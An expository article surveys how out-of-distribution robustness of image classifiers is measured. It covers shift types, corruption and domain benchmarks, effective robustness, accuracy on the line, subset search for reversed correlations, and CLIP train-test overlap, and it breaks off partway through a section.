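# Measuring Progress Toward Human-Like Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Machine Learning

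## Out-of-distribution robustness and what it means to call it human-like

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ systematically from its training data. Examples of such inputs include foggy photographs, X-rays from a new hospital and puzzles of an unfamiliar type. Researchers measure this robustness with finite sets of altered or unfamiliar inputs, and they often compare systems with people, because people cope with many such changes without special preparation.

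A cow on a beach is a simple example of an out-of-distribution input. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists the labels that Clarifai, an image-tagging service, returned for three pictures of cows. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third picture, also in an unusual setting, the listed labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

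Three pictures cannot establish why the cow was not recognised. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual explanation at length. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, and it derives its rule from labelled examples, called training data. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a rule that responds to grass does nearly as well on them as a rule that responds to cows, and nothing in the examples favours the second.

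*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the example of cows on pasture and camels on sand. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 48 of 50 cow pictures show grass and 48 of 50 camel pictures show sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" labels 96 of the 100 correctly, and it would score about the same on new pictures from the same source. If instead half of each animal's pictures showed grass and half showed sand, the rule would label only 50 of 100 correctly, no better than guessing.

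### Distributions and how they shift

A distribution here is the probability of each combination of input X and label Y in a setting, written P(X,Y). Developers usually split their labelled data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so the test is in-distribution. If the test data come from a different distribution, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

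Beery and her co-authors built both tests from one collection of wildlife photographs taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained models on pictures taken on even days at ten locations. The first test used pictures taken on odd days at the same locations, which is close to an in-distribution test. The second used pictures from nine other locations in the same region, with the same kinds of animals but new backgrounds.

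The cost of a shift has a simple expression. Let R̂ be a classifier's error rate on its training examples, R(P) its expected error rate on the distribution P that those examples came from, and R(Q) its expected error rate on the distribution Q that it meets in use. Then

R(Q) = R̂ + [R(P) − R̂] + [R(Q) − R(P)].

Classical learning theory deals with the first bracket, the gap between a finite sample and the distribution P it was drawn from. More data from P shrinks that gap. The second bracket is zero if Q equals P. Otherwise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises, it depends on where people deploy the system, and studying P alone cannot reveal it.

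The available remedies for the second bracket depend on which part of the distribution has changed. P(X,Y) factors into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how probable each label is given the input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The cow on the beach is an example, because beach scenes become more frequent but a picture of a cow on a beach is still labelled "cow". The grass rule still fails because it uses only part of the picture, and the probability of "cow" given grass has changed even though the probability given the whole picture has not.

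*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, derives a correction for the case where only P(X) changes. The correction weights each training example by Q(X)/P(X), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. If beach pictures make up 1 per cent of the training data and 20 per cent of the pictures met in use, each one gets a weight of 20. But if beach pictures had no chance of entering the training data, the denominator is zero and the method gives no answer. Many of the cases people have in mind when they discuss robustness involve inputs that, like these, could not have appeared in training.

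Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. A cough becomes stronger evidence of illness, so P(Y|X) also changes here, and a diagnostic model that was well calibrated before the epidemic will miss cases.

When the task itself changes, the same input has a different correct answer. This is usually called concept shift. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that is local news for one paper and world news for another. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to labels that did not exist in training, as when a classifier that knows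 only cats and dogs receives a fox, and calls this semantic shift. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term OOD for such new classes, while others also apply it to changes of style, context or domain. The narrower usage hardly applies to the cow example. Most robustness tests keep the labels fixed and alter the inputs, so a right answer still exists and a person can be asked for it.

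### The kinds of shift that tests use

These formulas classify a shift by which factor moves, an approach that *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls "mechanistic". The designers of tests more often start from what has happened in the world:

- Corruption degrades the input, as noise, blur, snow or heavy compression does to a photograph.
- A new place or time supplies inputs from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital or a later year.
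- Subpopulations can change in proportion, so that a group that was rare in training, and on which the model is weak, becomes common in use.
- A spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data, can break elsewhere, as grass and cows part company on a beach.
- In a deliberate attack, someone computes a small alteration that will make one particular model fail.
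- An unfamiliar task asks for something the system has not been trained to do, and it may have to work out the rule before it can answer.

These kinds of shift overlap. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to guide its predictions. A scan from a new hospital then comes from a new place and also breaks a correlation the detector relied on. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that the OOD label indicates a mismatch between training and evaluation but doesn't specify what changed.

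*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, describes two of these kinds of shift with a single formula. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups, each with its own distribution and its own weight in the mixture. If a domain has zero weight in training and a positive weight in the test, the shift is to a new place or time. If every test domain was present in training and only the weights differ, the shift is in subpopulations. Researchers tend to report the average error for new domains and the error on the group with the highest error for subpopulations, since a good average can hide a group on which the model performs badly.

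Corruptions and adversarial attacks both alter an image without changing its label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes them by how robustness is measured. Corruption robustness is the average probability of a correct answer across alterations, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any alteration below a given size can produce, with the alteration chosen for that particular model. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other, so a claim that it has become "more robust" is incomplete without the alterations tested and how the score combines them.

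### Three claims in one phrase

The idea of a right answer already involves a human standard. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors illustrate this with a toy problem of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars are larger and always sit in two opposite corners, while the moons sit in the other two. A model can therefore solve the problem by shape, by counting white pixels or by position. All three rules work on an in-distribution test, but moving the shapes or varying their size can distinguish them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors grant that the intended rule is a matter of opinion, but most people would say it is shape.

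Calling a system's robustness human-like goes further than this, and the phrase can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the system is as accurate as people on the same altered inputs, which is better called human-level robustness. This claim concerns only the total number of correct answers, which is enough for many purposes. In medicine, one may well want a system that gets more right than people do.

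The word "human-like" suggests a stronger claim, that the system also tends to make errors on the same inputs as people. Equal accuracy does not imply this. If a person and a model each label the same 100 blurred photographs and each gets 80 right, the 20 that each gets wrong may overlap completely, partly, or not at all.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures the difference with a statistic called error consistency. The calculation starts with the share of photographs on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, have an expected agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed − expected) / (1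 − expected).

| Errors in common, out of 20 each | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 (chance) | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Both observers have 80 per cent accuracy in every row. Raw agreement is a poor guide here, particularly when both observers are accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, point out that two observers with 95 per cent accuracy must agree on at least 90 per cent of the images even if they share no errors.

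A high κ may not always be desirable. Someone building a model of human vision wants one, but a doctor working with a diagnostic system might prefer the bottom row, where at least one of the two is right about every image, if there is some way to tell which.

Error consistency measures only whether answers are right or wrong, so a person who mistakes a blurred cow for a horse and a model that mistakes it for a teapot count as agreeing. Two systems can also produce the same answers by different methods, as two sorting algorithms do. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model works as people do.

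The most ambitious claim is that the system copes with kinds of shift that nobody listed in advance, which can be called open-ended robustness. People seem to have a good deal of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention how easily they deal with a new Instagram filter. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls a new case from a familiar range a "known unknown" and a situation that the system's creators could not have foreseen an "unknown unknown". (That paper uses "robustness" only for known unknowns, a narrower use than the one here.) It also distinguishes the system's experience from its developer's. If an engineer expects fog and writes a fog filter into the software, the system handles fog without having met any, but partly because the engineer had. A "developer-aware" standard gives credit only for situations new to both the system and its developer.

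Open-ended robustness is hard to measure because someone has to choose a definite set of shifts for any test, and those shifts are known once the test is public. A score can therefore count as evidence of open-ended robustness only with an argument about the shifts the test left out.

### Two inferences

That argument is an inference from a test suite, a fixed collection of test sets, to situations outside it. Hendrycks and Dietterich make it explicitly. Their test set applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to a standard collection of photographs, and they write that improvements on it "should indicate general robustness gains", since the corruptions are numerous and diverse. The inference is reasonable, and test suites would have little point without something like it, but it needs a premise about how the tested shifts relate to the untested ones. The textbook gives an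 extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", with the pictures unchanged. No classifier could have prepared for that. Koh and colleagues, who set out to build a practical benchmark, also accept that one cannot expect models to generalise to arbitrary shifts. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) report in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that theory offers no guarantees for the general case. People have no guarantee either, and according to the same paper they manage because evolution and experience have given them good assumptions about how the world behaves. How far a test suite's results apply beyond it depends on which premise connects it to other situations and how good the evidence for that premise is.

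The other inference, from gains on narrow tasks to general competence, is often sound for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that we are right to take this skill as a sign of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers, or from more practice than any person could do, and then the same score isn't evidence of such an ability. Long before deep learning, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that success on narrow tasks need not be progress towards general intelligence.

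Either of the two inferences can fail while the other holds. A classifier might recognise cows everywhere on Earth and in all weather, including conditions that no test had covered, and still be no closer to being able to read a map.

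## How shifted test sets are built and scored

Both inferences start from a score. Its meaning depends on where the shifted inputs came from and what researchers compare it with. Approaches to both have changed since the first widely used tests appeared around 2019.

### Three ways to obtain shifted inputs

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s its test set was the usual measure of progress in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Although they intended no shift, models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures.

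Models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test set as on the old one, which would be unlikely if the best scores had come from years of tuning to the old set's particular pictures. Part of the drop in accuracy came from how the new pictures were chosen. Paid workers had looked at candidate pictures and said whether each showed its category. The share who say yes, called the selection frequency, is a rough measure of how easy a picture is. Recht and colleagues matched the new pictures to the old on this measure, but with only a few workers per picture the estimates were noisy, and some pictures seemed easier than they were by chance. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

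*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It gives each test image a confusion score, computed from the probabilities that models assign to each label. It finds that shifted test sets contain more high-scoring images, and that this accounts for much of the lost accuracy. A re-collected test set may therefore mostly measure how well a model classifies harder images of the usual kind.

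Corrupting existing images gives the experimenter control over what changes. The corruption test of Hendrycks and Dietterich, called ImageNet-C, starts from ImageNet's test photographs. Some of its 15 corruptions are much harder than others, so the score adjusts for difficulty. Let E(f,s,c) be the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f,c) = [E(f,1,c) + … + E(f,5,c)] / [E(AlexNet,1,c) + … + E(AlexNet,5,c)],

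and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(f,c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an mCE of about 77. Its error rate on clean photographs was also much lower than AlexNet's (about 24 per cent against 43), so its mCE reflects general accuracy as well as resistance to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error under corruption before dividing. They found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets on that measure.

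ImageNet-C is now weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar conditions, because many models are trained on similar noise and blur. Corruption tests are still used as parts of wider suites. For example, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) includes a corruption test for systems that combine several kinds of input, as well as tests in which one kind is missing.

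The third approach is to test on data from places or times left out of training, as Koh and colleagues did in WILDS, which grew to ten datasets. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model classifies patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital left out of training. Koh and colleagues' baseline models correctly classified about 93 per cent of held-out patches from the training hospitals and about 70 per cent from the new hospital.

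Here the corrections have mostly concerned how training methods are compared. DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, evaluated 14 methods with the same procedure. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, this showed that much of the progress reported in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation. *Spawrious* (2023) recounts that after careful tuning, methods designed for new domains did about as well on average as standard training, which minimises the average error on the training data. NICO++, a later dataset of 200,000 images, came with measures of how much the inputs and the labelling shift, which showed that the older datasets covered a narrow range of shifts.

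Large pretrained models add another difficulty, because CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, scores highly on the standard sets without training on them specifically. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also found that the domains within those sets are poorly separated, and it used a wider range of target datasets, with new labels as well as new kinds of picture.

### Effective robustness

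ResNet-50's two scores conflict because accuracy under shift depends partly on how good a model is in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) accounts for this by replacing the single reference network with a curve drawn through many ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve.

The curve starts with a group of baseline models, each with an in-distribution accuracy x and an accuracy under shift y. A straight line through the raw accuracies would eventually predict more than 100 per cent or less than zero. Raw accuracy also understates differences near the top, where a rise from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors. The usual remedy is to convert each accuracy to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)], and to fit the line on that scale:

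logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b.

Converting back gives the predicted accuracy under shift, β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit is the inverse of logit. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f)).

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80 per cent in-distribution accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its predicted odds under shift are 2 to 1, or 66.7 per cent accuracy.

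| Model (invented) | In-distribution | Predicted under shift | Measured under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Baseline 2 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Baseline 3 | 90.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |
| Model A | 80.0% | 66.7% | 72.0% | +5.3 points |
| Model B | 90.0% | 81.8% | 80.0% | −1.8 points |

Model B is more accurate under shift, so someone choosing a model to use would pick it, but only Model A has gained something beyond general accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy is also an unreliable guide to that gain, because the baselines' drops shrink from 16.7 to 15 to 8.2 points as they improve, even though all three lie exactly on the curve.

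Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models. On shifts that arise naturally, most techniques intended to make models robust gave little or none. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

### Accuracy on the line

Measuring effective robustness requires baseline models to lie close to a curve, which theory does not guarantee. The standard bounds use a distance between the two distributions to limit how far a model's accuracies on them can differ. When that distance is large, the bounds allow models with the same in-distribution accuracy to have very different accuracies under shift.

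In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its in-distribution accuracy. They used the probit scale, which, much like the logit, stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On many shifts the points formed a nearly straight line. For ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models (an R² of 0.996). For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, R² was 0.997 on a re-collected version and 0.990 on a version with artificial fog.

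The pattern also held on some shifts from real applications. In the satellite-image dataset from WILDS, models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018 and scored by their accuracy on the worst region. R² was 0.984. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or using as little as 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures moved it along the line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an input by looking up similar training examples, lay on the same line as deep networks.

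The fit was looser elsewhere. On the WILDS wildlife images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, with R² of 0.881 and 0.536 respectively. Adding Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend. The fit was worst on Camelyon17, where models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, but heavily altering the training images reduced it considerably.

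Miller and colleagues infer that, where the linear relationship holds, improving ordinary accuracy reliably improves accuracy under shift. This helps anyone deploying a model, although models still lose accuracy under shift, often a lot. But it makes the shifted test less useful as a benchmark. If the ordinary test predicts the shifted scores with an R² of 0.996, the shifted test ranks models almost as the ordinary one does, so it provides little evidence of whether any model has become more robust beyond the gains that come with higher ordinary accuracy.

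### When models have different training data

The calculation also assumes that one test set is in-distribution for every model. That was reasonable when nearly everyone trained on ImageNet, but CLIP and its successors were trained on other datasets. Earlier papers still used ImageNet as the in-distribution test set and reported large gains in effective robustness for CLIP.

Shi and colleagues showed that this choice can change which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models, and so looked more robust, when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy. The order reversed when it showed accuracy on a held-out YFCC test. A model does comparatively badly on an "in-distribution" test that does not match its training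 data, so the curve predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted test, and the model's actual score looks like a gain in robustness.

Their remedy is to predict the shifted accuracy from two in-distribution accuracies, x and y, one for each source of training data:

β(x,y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

When accuracy on a second test is added as a predictor, the fitted line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the distance above it. Shi and colleagues took models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet or on mixtures of the two, and tested them on a re-collected CIFAR set. The ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points under the single-test method and 0.56 with both tests. The average prediction error over all 148 models also fell, from 2.22 points to 0.95. One extra parameter among 148 models would not by itself cut the error by more than half, although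 a second predictor nearly always improves a fit somewhat. CLIP's gains on ImageNet-like tests also shrank.

The method needs a matching test set for each source of training data, so researchers cannot use it properly on a model whose developer keeps the training data secret. It also assumes that the sources resemble one another more than any of them resembles the shifted test. This is plausible when the training data are photographs and the shifted test consists of sketches, but doubtful when the model was trained on much of the web, including sketches.

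### Tests that leave the harmful correlations in place

On popular benchmarks, the models that do best in-distribution also tend to do best under shift, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This is puzzling if models rely on spurious correlations, because the more a model relies on grass to recognise cows, the more accuracy it should lose under a shift that separates the two. Standard training also often beats methods designed to ignore unreliable cues. One might conclude from these results that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice.

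Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these test sets change the pictures without changing the spurious correlations enough to hurt a model that relies on them. Such a benchmark is misspecified because it cannot detect the reliance that robust training methods are meant to reduce.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model correctly classifies 98 per cent of animal pictures with the usual background and 50 per cent of those with an unusual one, while a second model ignores the background and gets 90 per cent of both right. If 96 per cent of the pictures in the in-distribution test have the usual background, the first model scores 96.1 per cent and the second 90. On a new test where 90 per cent of pictures have the usual background, the first model still leads, with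 93.2 per cent. The second model scores higher only when fewer than five in six pictures have the usual background. When one in five do, the first model scores 59.6 per cent.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives the condition that non-causal correlations must either reverse under shift or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

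Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label, meets the condition by design. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses a version in which two domains have colour-label correlations of +90 and +80 per cent and a third has −90 per cent. The baseline methods are accurate in the first two domains and do badly in the third. *OoD-Bench* (2021) had already distinguished shifts like this one, in which the relation between a feature and the label changes, from "diversity shift", in which the new data contain features that the old data lacked. *Spawrious* similarly criticised the satellite images in WILDS because the test pictures are several years newer but do not reverse the correlations found in training.

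Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. If the conditions always remove the line, those datasets cannot meet them. But a dataset without the line does not necessarily meet the conditions, because the line can fail for other reasons. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on a coloured MNIST showed a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when few training labels were wrong, and a negative one when many were. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels kept the correlation positive. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that under a spurious correlation the points formed a moon shape, which a single correlation figure summarises poorly. A benchmark without the line therefore still needs an independent reason to think that spurious features are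 the cause.

The term "misspecified" is also open to question, because the shifts in some benchmarks, such as WILDS, come from real applications. If a correlation usually survives the move to a new hospital, a model will usually be right to use it. Stanford HAI quotes Salaudeen's reply that some critical situations call for models that are more robust to spurious correlations than standard training on very large datasets makes them. The disagreement is partly about how often harmful reversals happen in use, which an audit of existing benchmarks cannot settle. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unstaged events, such as a pandemic, that disturb the usual correlations. Tests built from these events would be realistic and would also show how models perform when the correlations change, but so far the researchers have found only a few suitable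 datasets.

### Searching for the images where the line breaks

A spurious correlation can be harmless on average and still reduce accuracy in some cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases inside existing test sets, including a four-camera version of the wildlife pictures that Beery and her co-authors collected. Salaudeen's team trained 2,980 models on pictures from three camera locations and tested them on 6,122 pictures from the fourth. Across the models, accuracy at the training locations and accuracy at the fourth had a correlation of 0.89. On 1,000 of the 6,122 pictures, the correlation was −0.77, so models that were more accurate at the training locations tended to be less accurate on these pictures. The 1,000 included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while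 the pictures left out included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

Their method, OODSelect, finds such subsets by direct search. It starts from a table recording which test items each model got right. For any subset, the table gives every model's accuracy on it, and hence the correlation with in-distribution accuracy across models. The search fixes a subset size S and looks for the items that make the correlation as low as possible. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each item j gets a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

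corr(acc_id, acc_s) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²,

where acc_s is accuracy on the weighted items and the second term keeps the total weight near S.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues follow the convention of treating correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as negligible. For each test set, the table below gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

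| Test set | Items | Pearson, all items | Largest reversed subset | Share of items | Pearson, subset | Rank, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects from four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
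| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife pictures | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a reversed subset larger than half the test set, and the effect is small for the sketches. In two of the seven rows the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models may be producing the reversal there, although Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the rank correlations don't change their conclusions.

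A more basic worry is that a search for images on which better models fail is bound to find some by chance. Even if luck alone decided which images a model of a given overall accuracy got right, weaker models would happen to do well on some of the thousands of images, and a subset of those would show a negative correlation. That correlation would not recur with new models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the images with 60 per cent of their models, tune the procedure with another 20 per cent and report correlations only for the remaining 20 per cent. The negative correlation persists in this last group, so luck in the first group cannot explain it.

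The held-out models might still resemble the others too closely, so a further test used one family of networks to choose the images and a different family to measure the correlation. In the chest X-rays, the dataset with the strongest effect, the reversal became weaker but did not vanish. Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation of the full set. Images chosen because CLIP represented them as very unlike the training images mostly kept it too, which suggests that the search is not selecting images for their unfamiliar appearance.

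These checks make it hard to dismiss the subsets as an artefact of the search, but they do not show that spurious correlations are the cause. A group of mislabelled images would also produce a negative correlation if the better models were the ones marked wrong, as happens when a bobcat is labelled "cat" and the models best at recognising bobcats disagree. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compare their subsets with the images that models most often misclassify, where the correlation is usually near zero, and conclude that OODSelect is not simply finding difficult or randomly mislabelled items. But when nearly every model gets an image wrong, there is little variation left to correlate with anything, so the comparison does little to rule out mislabelled images that only the better models get "wrong".

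A subset's size can also overstate how many of its images better models do worse on. Adding images that every model gets right changes all the models' scores together but doesn't change their order. If better models did worse on 100 images, adding 900 that every model gets right would still leave a clear negative correlation across all 1,000. The negative correlation on the 55,000 X-rays could therefore come from a smaller number of them.

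The held-out models are tested only on the images that the search selected, so the results have not yet been shown to hold for new images of the same kind. Collecting such images would require a description of what the selected ones have in common. For the X-rays, medical records show a modest difference, with a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining applying to 68 per cent of the selected patients, against 61 per cent overall. For three sets of ordinary photographs and drawings, the researchers had AI models propose descriptions, such as motion blur or extreme weather, but report that this did not give consistent results.

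Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of pooling unlike examples. They changed this to "can be" in the conference version, which fits the evidence better. But a correlation that is high over a whole test set may not hold in every part of it, and a hospital whose patients resemble the subset where the correlation is reversed would be wrong to choose a model by its average accuracy.

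The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, when they classified the pictures without additional training on these datasets. The correlations between their accuracies on the ordinary and the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness. Both groups of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or the models may have already trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

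## Whether the test is still new to the model

The web data used to train models such as CLIP may include public test sets. But a test can become less novel even if the training data contains none of its images, because the distribution shift between training and test data changes when developers change the training data.

When ImageNet-C, the corruption test, appeared in 2019, most models had trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so the added noise, blur, snow and compression were largely new to them. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contains plenty of noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C is a much smaller shift for a model trained on LAION-400M.

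This makes a rising score ambiguous. Suppose one model recognises 60 per cent of a set of sketches after training only on photographs, and another recognises 75 per cent after training on a million other sketches. The second scores higher, but the first may be more accurate on a style that is new to both. Measuring effective robustness does not remove the ambiguity, because a gain beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts may also come from a smaller shift between the training and test data.

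Train-test overlap can mean that the training data contain the test items themselves or that they contain the kind of shift the test is meant to introduce. Either can make the test familiar to the model, but two experiments on CLIP show how much the distinction matters.

### Removing the images most like the test

CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It then chooses the label whose phrase has the closest embedding to the image's. CLIP is far better than ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

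*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this advantage came from training images that closely resembled the test images. It measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings, which is close to 1 for duplicates. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04 per cent for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled 35 per cent of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69 per cent of those with duplicates.

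That correlation could arise because common, easily recognised objects are also the ones people draw most often. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test image t, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image,

m(t) = max s(t, z) over all ImageNet training images z,

and deleted every LAION image x for which s(t, x) > m(t). The remaining training set was no closer to any test image than ImageNet's had been. They started from a de-duplicated LAION of about 200 million images, with ImageNet's training set added, and deleted 8.3 million images to match ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million to match ImageNet-R.

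CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent on ImageNet-R. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would get about 14 per cent of the sketches right. CLIP therefore kept roughly 85 per cent of its advantage on sketches, which fell from about 36 points to about 31.

However, the deletion left many sketches in the training data. Similarity between embeddings reflects both a picture's content and its style, so a drawing of a dog can be more similar to a photograph of a dog than to a drawing of a cat. The rule then keeps the drawing of the cat. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained, and they did not claim to have measured CLIP's true out-of-distribution accuracy. That would have required a classifier that could find every sketch,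 and it was unclear whether some images, such as tattoos, should count as sketches.

### Training on photographs alone

A year later, a largely overlapping team built such a classifier (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from test sets by hand, as natural if the picture preserved fine texture, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, or as unclear. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION images and set the thresholds so that 98 per cent of the validation images assigned to each class belonged there.

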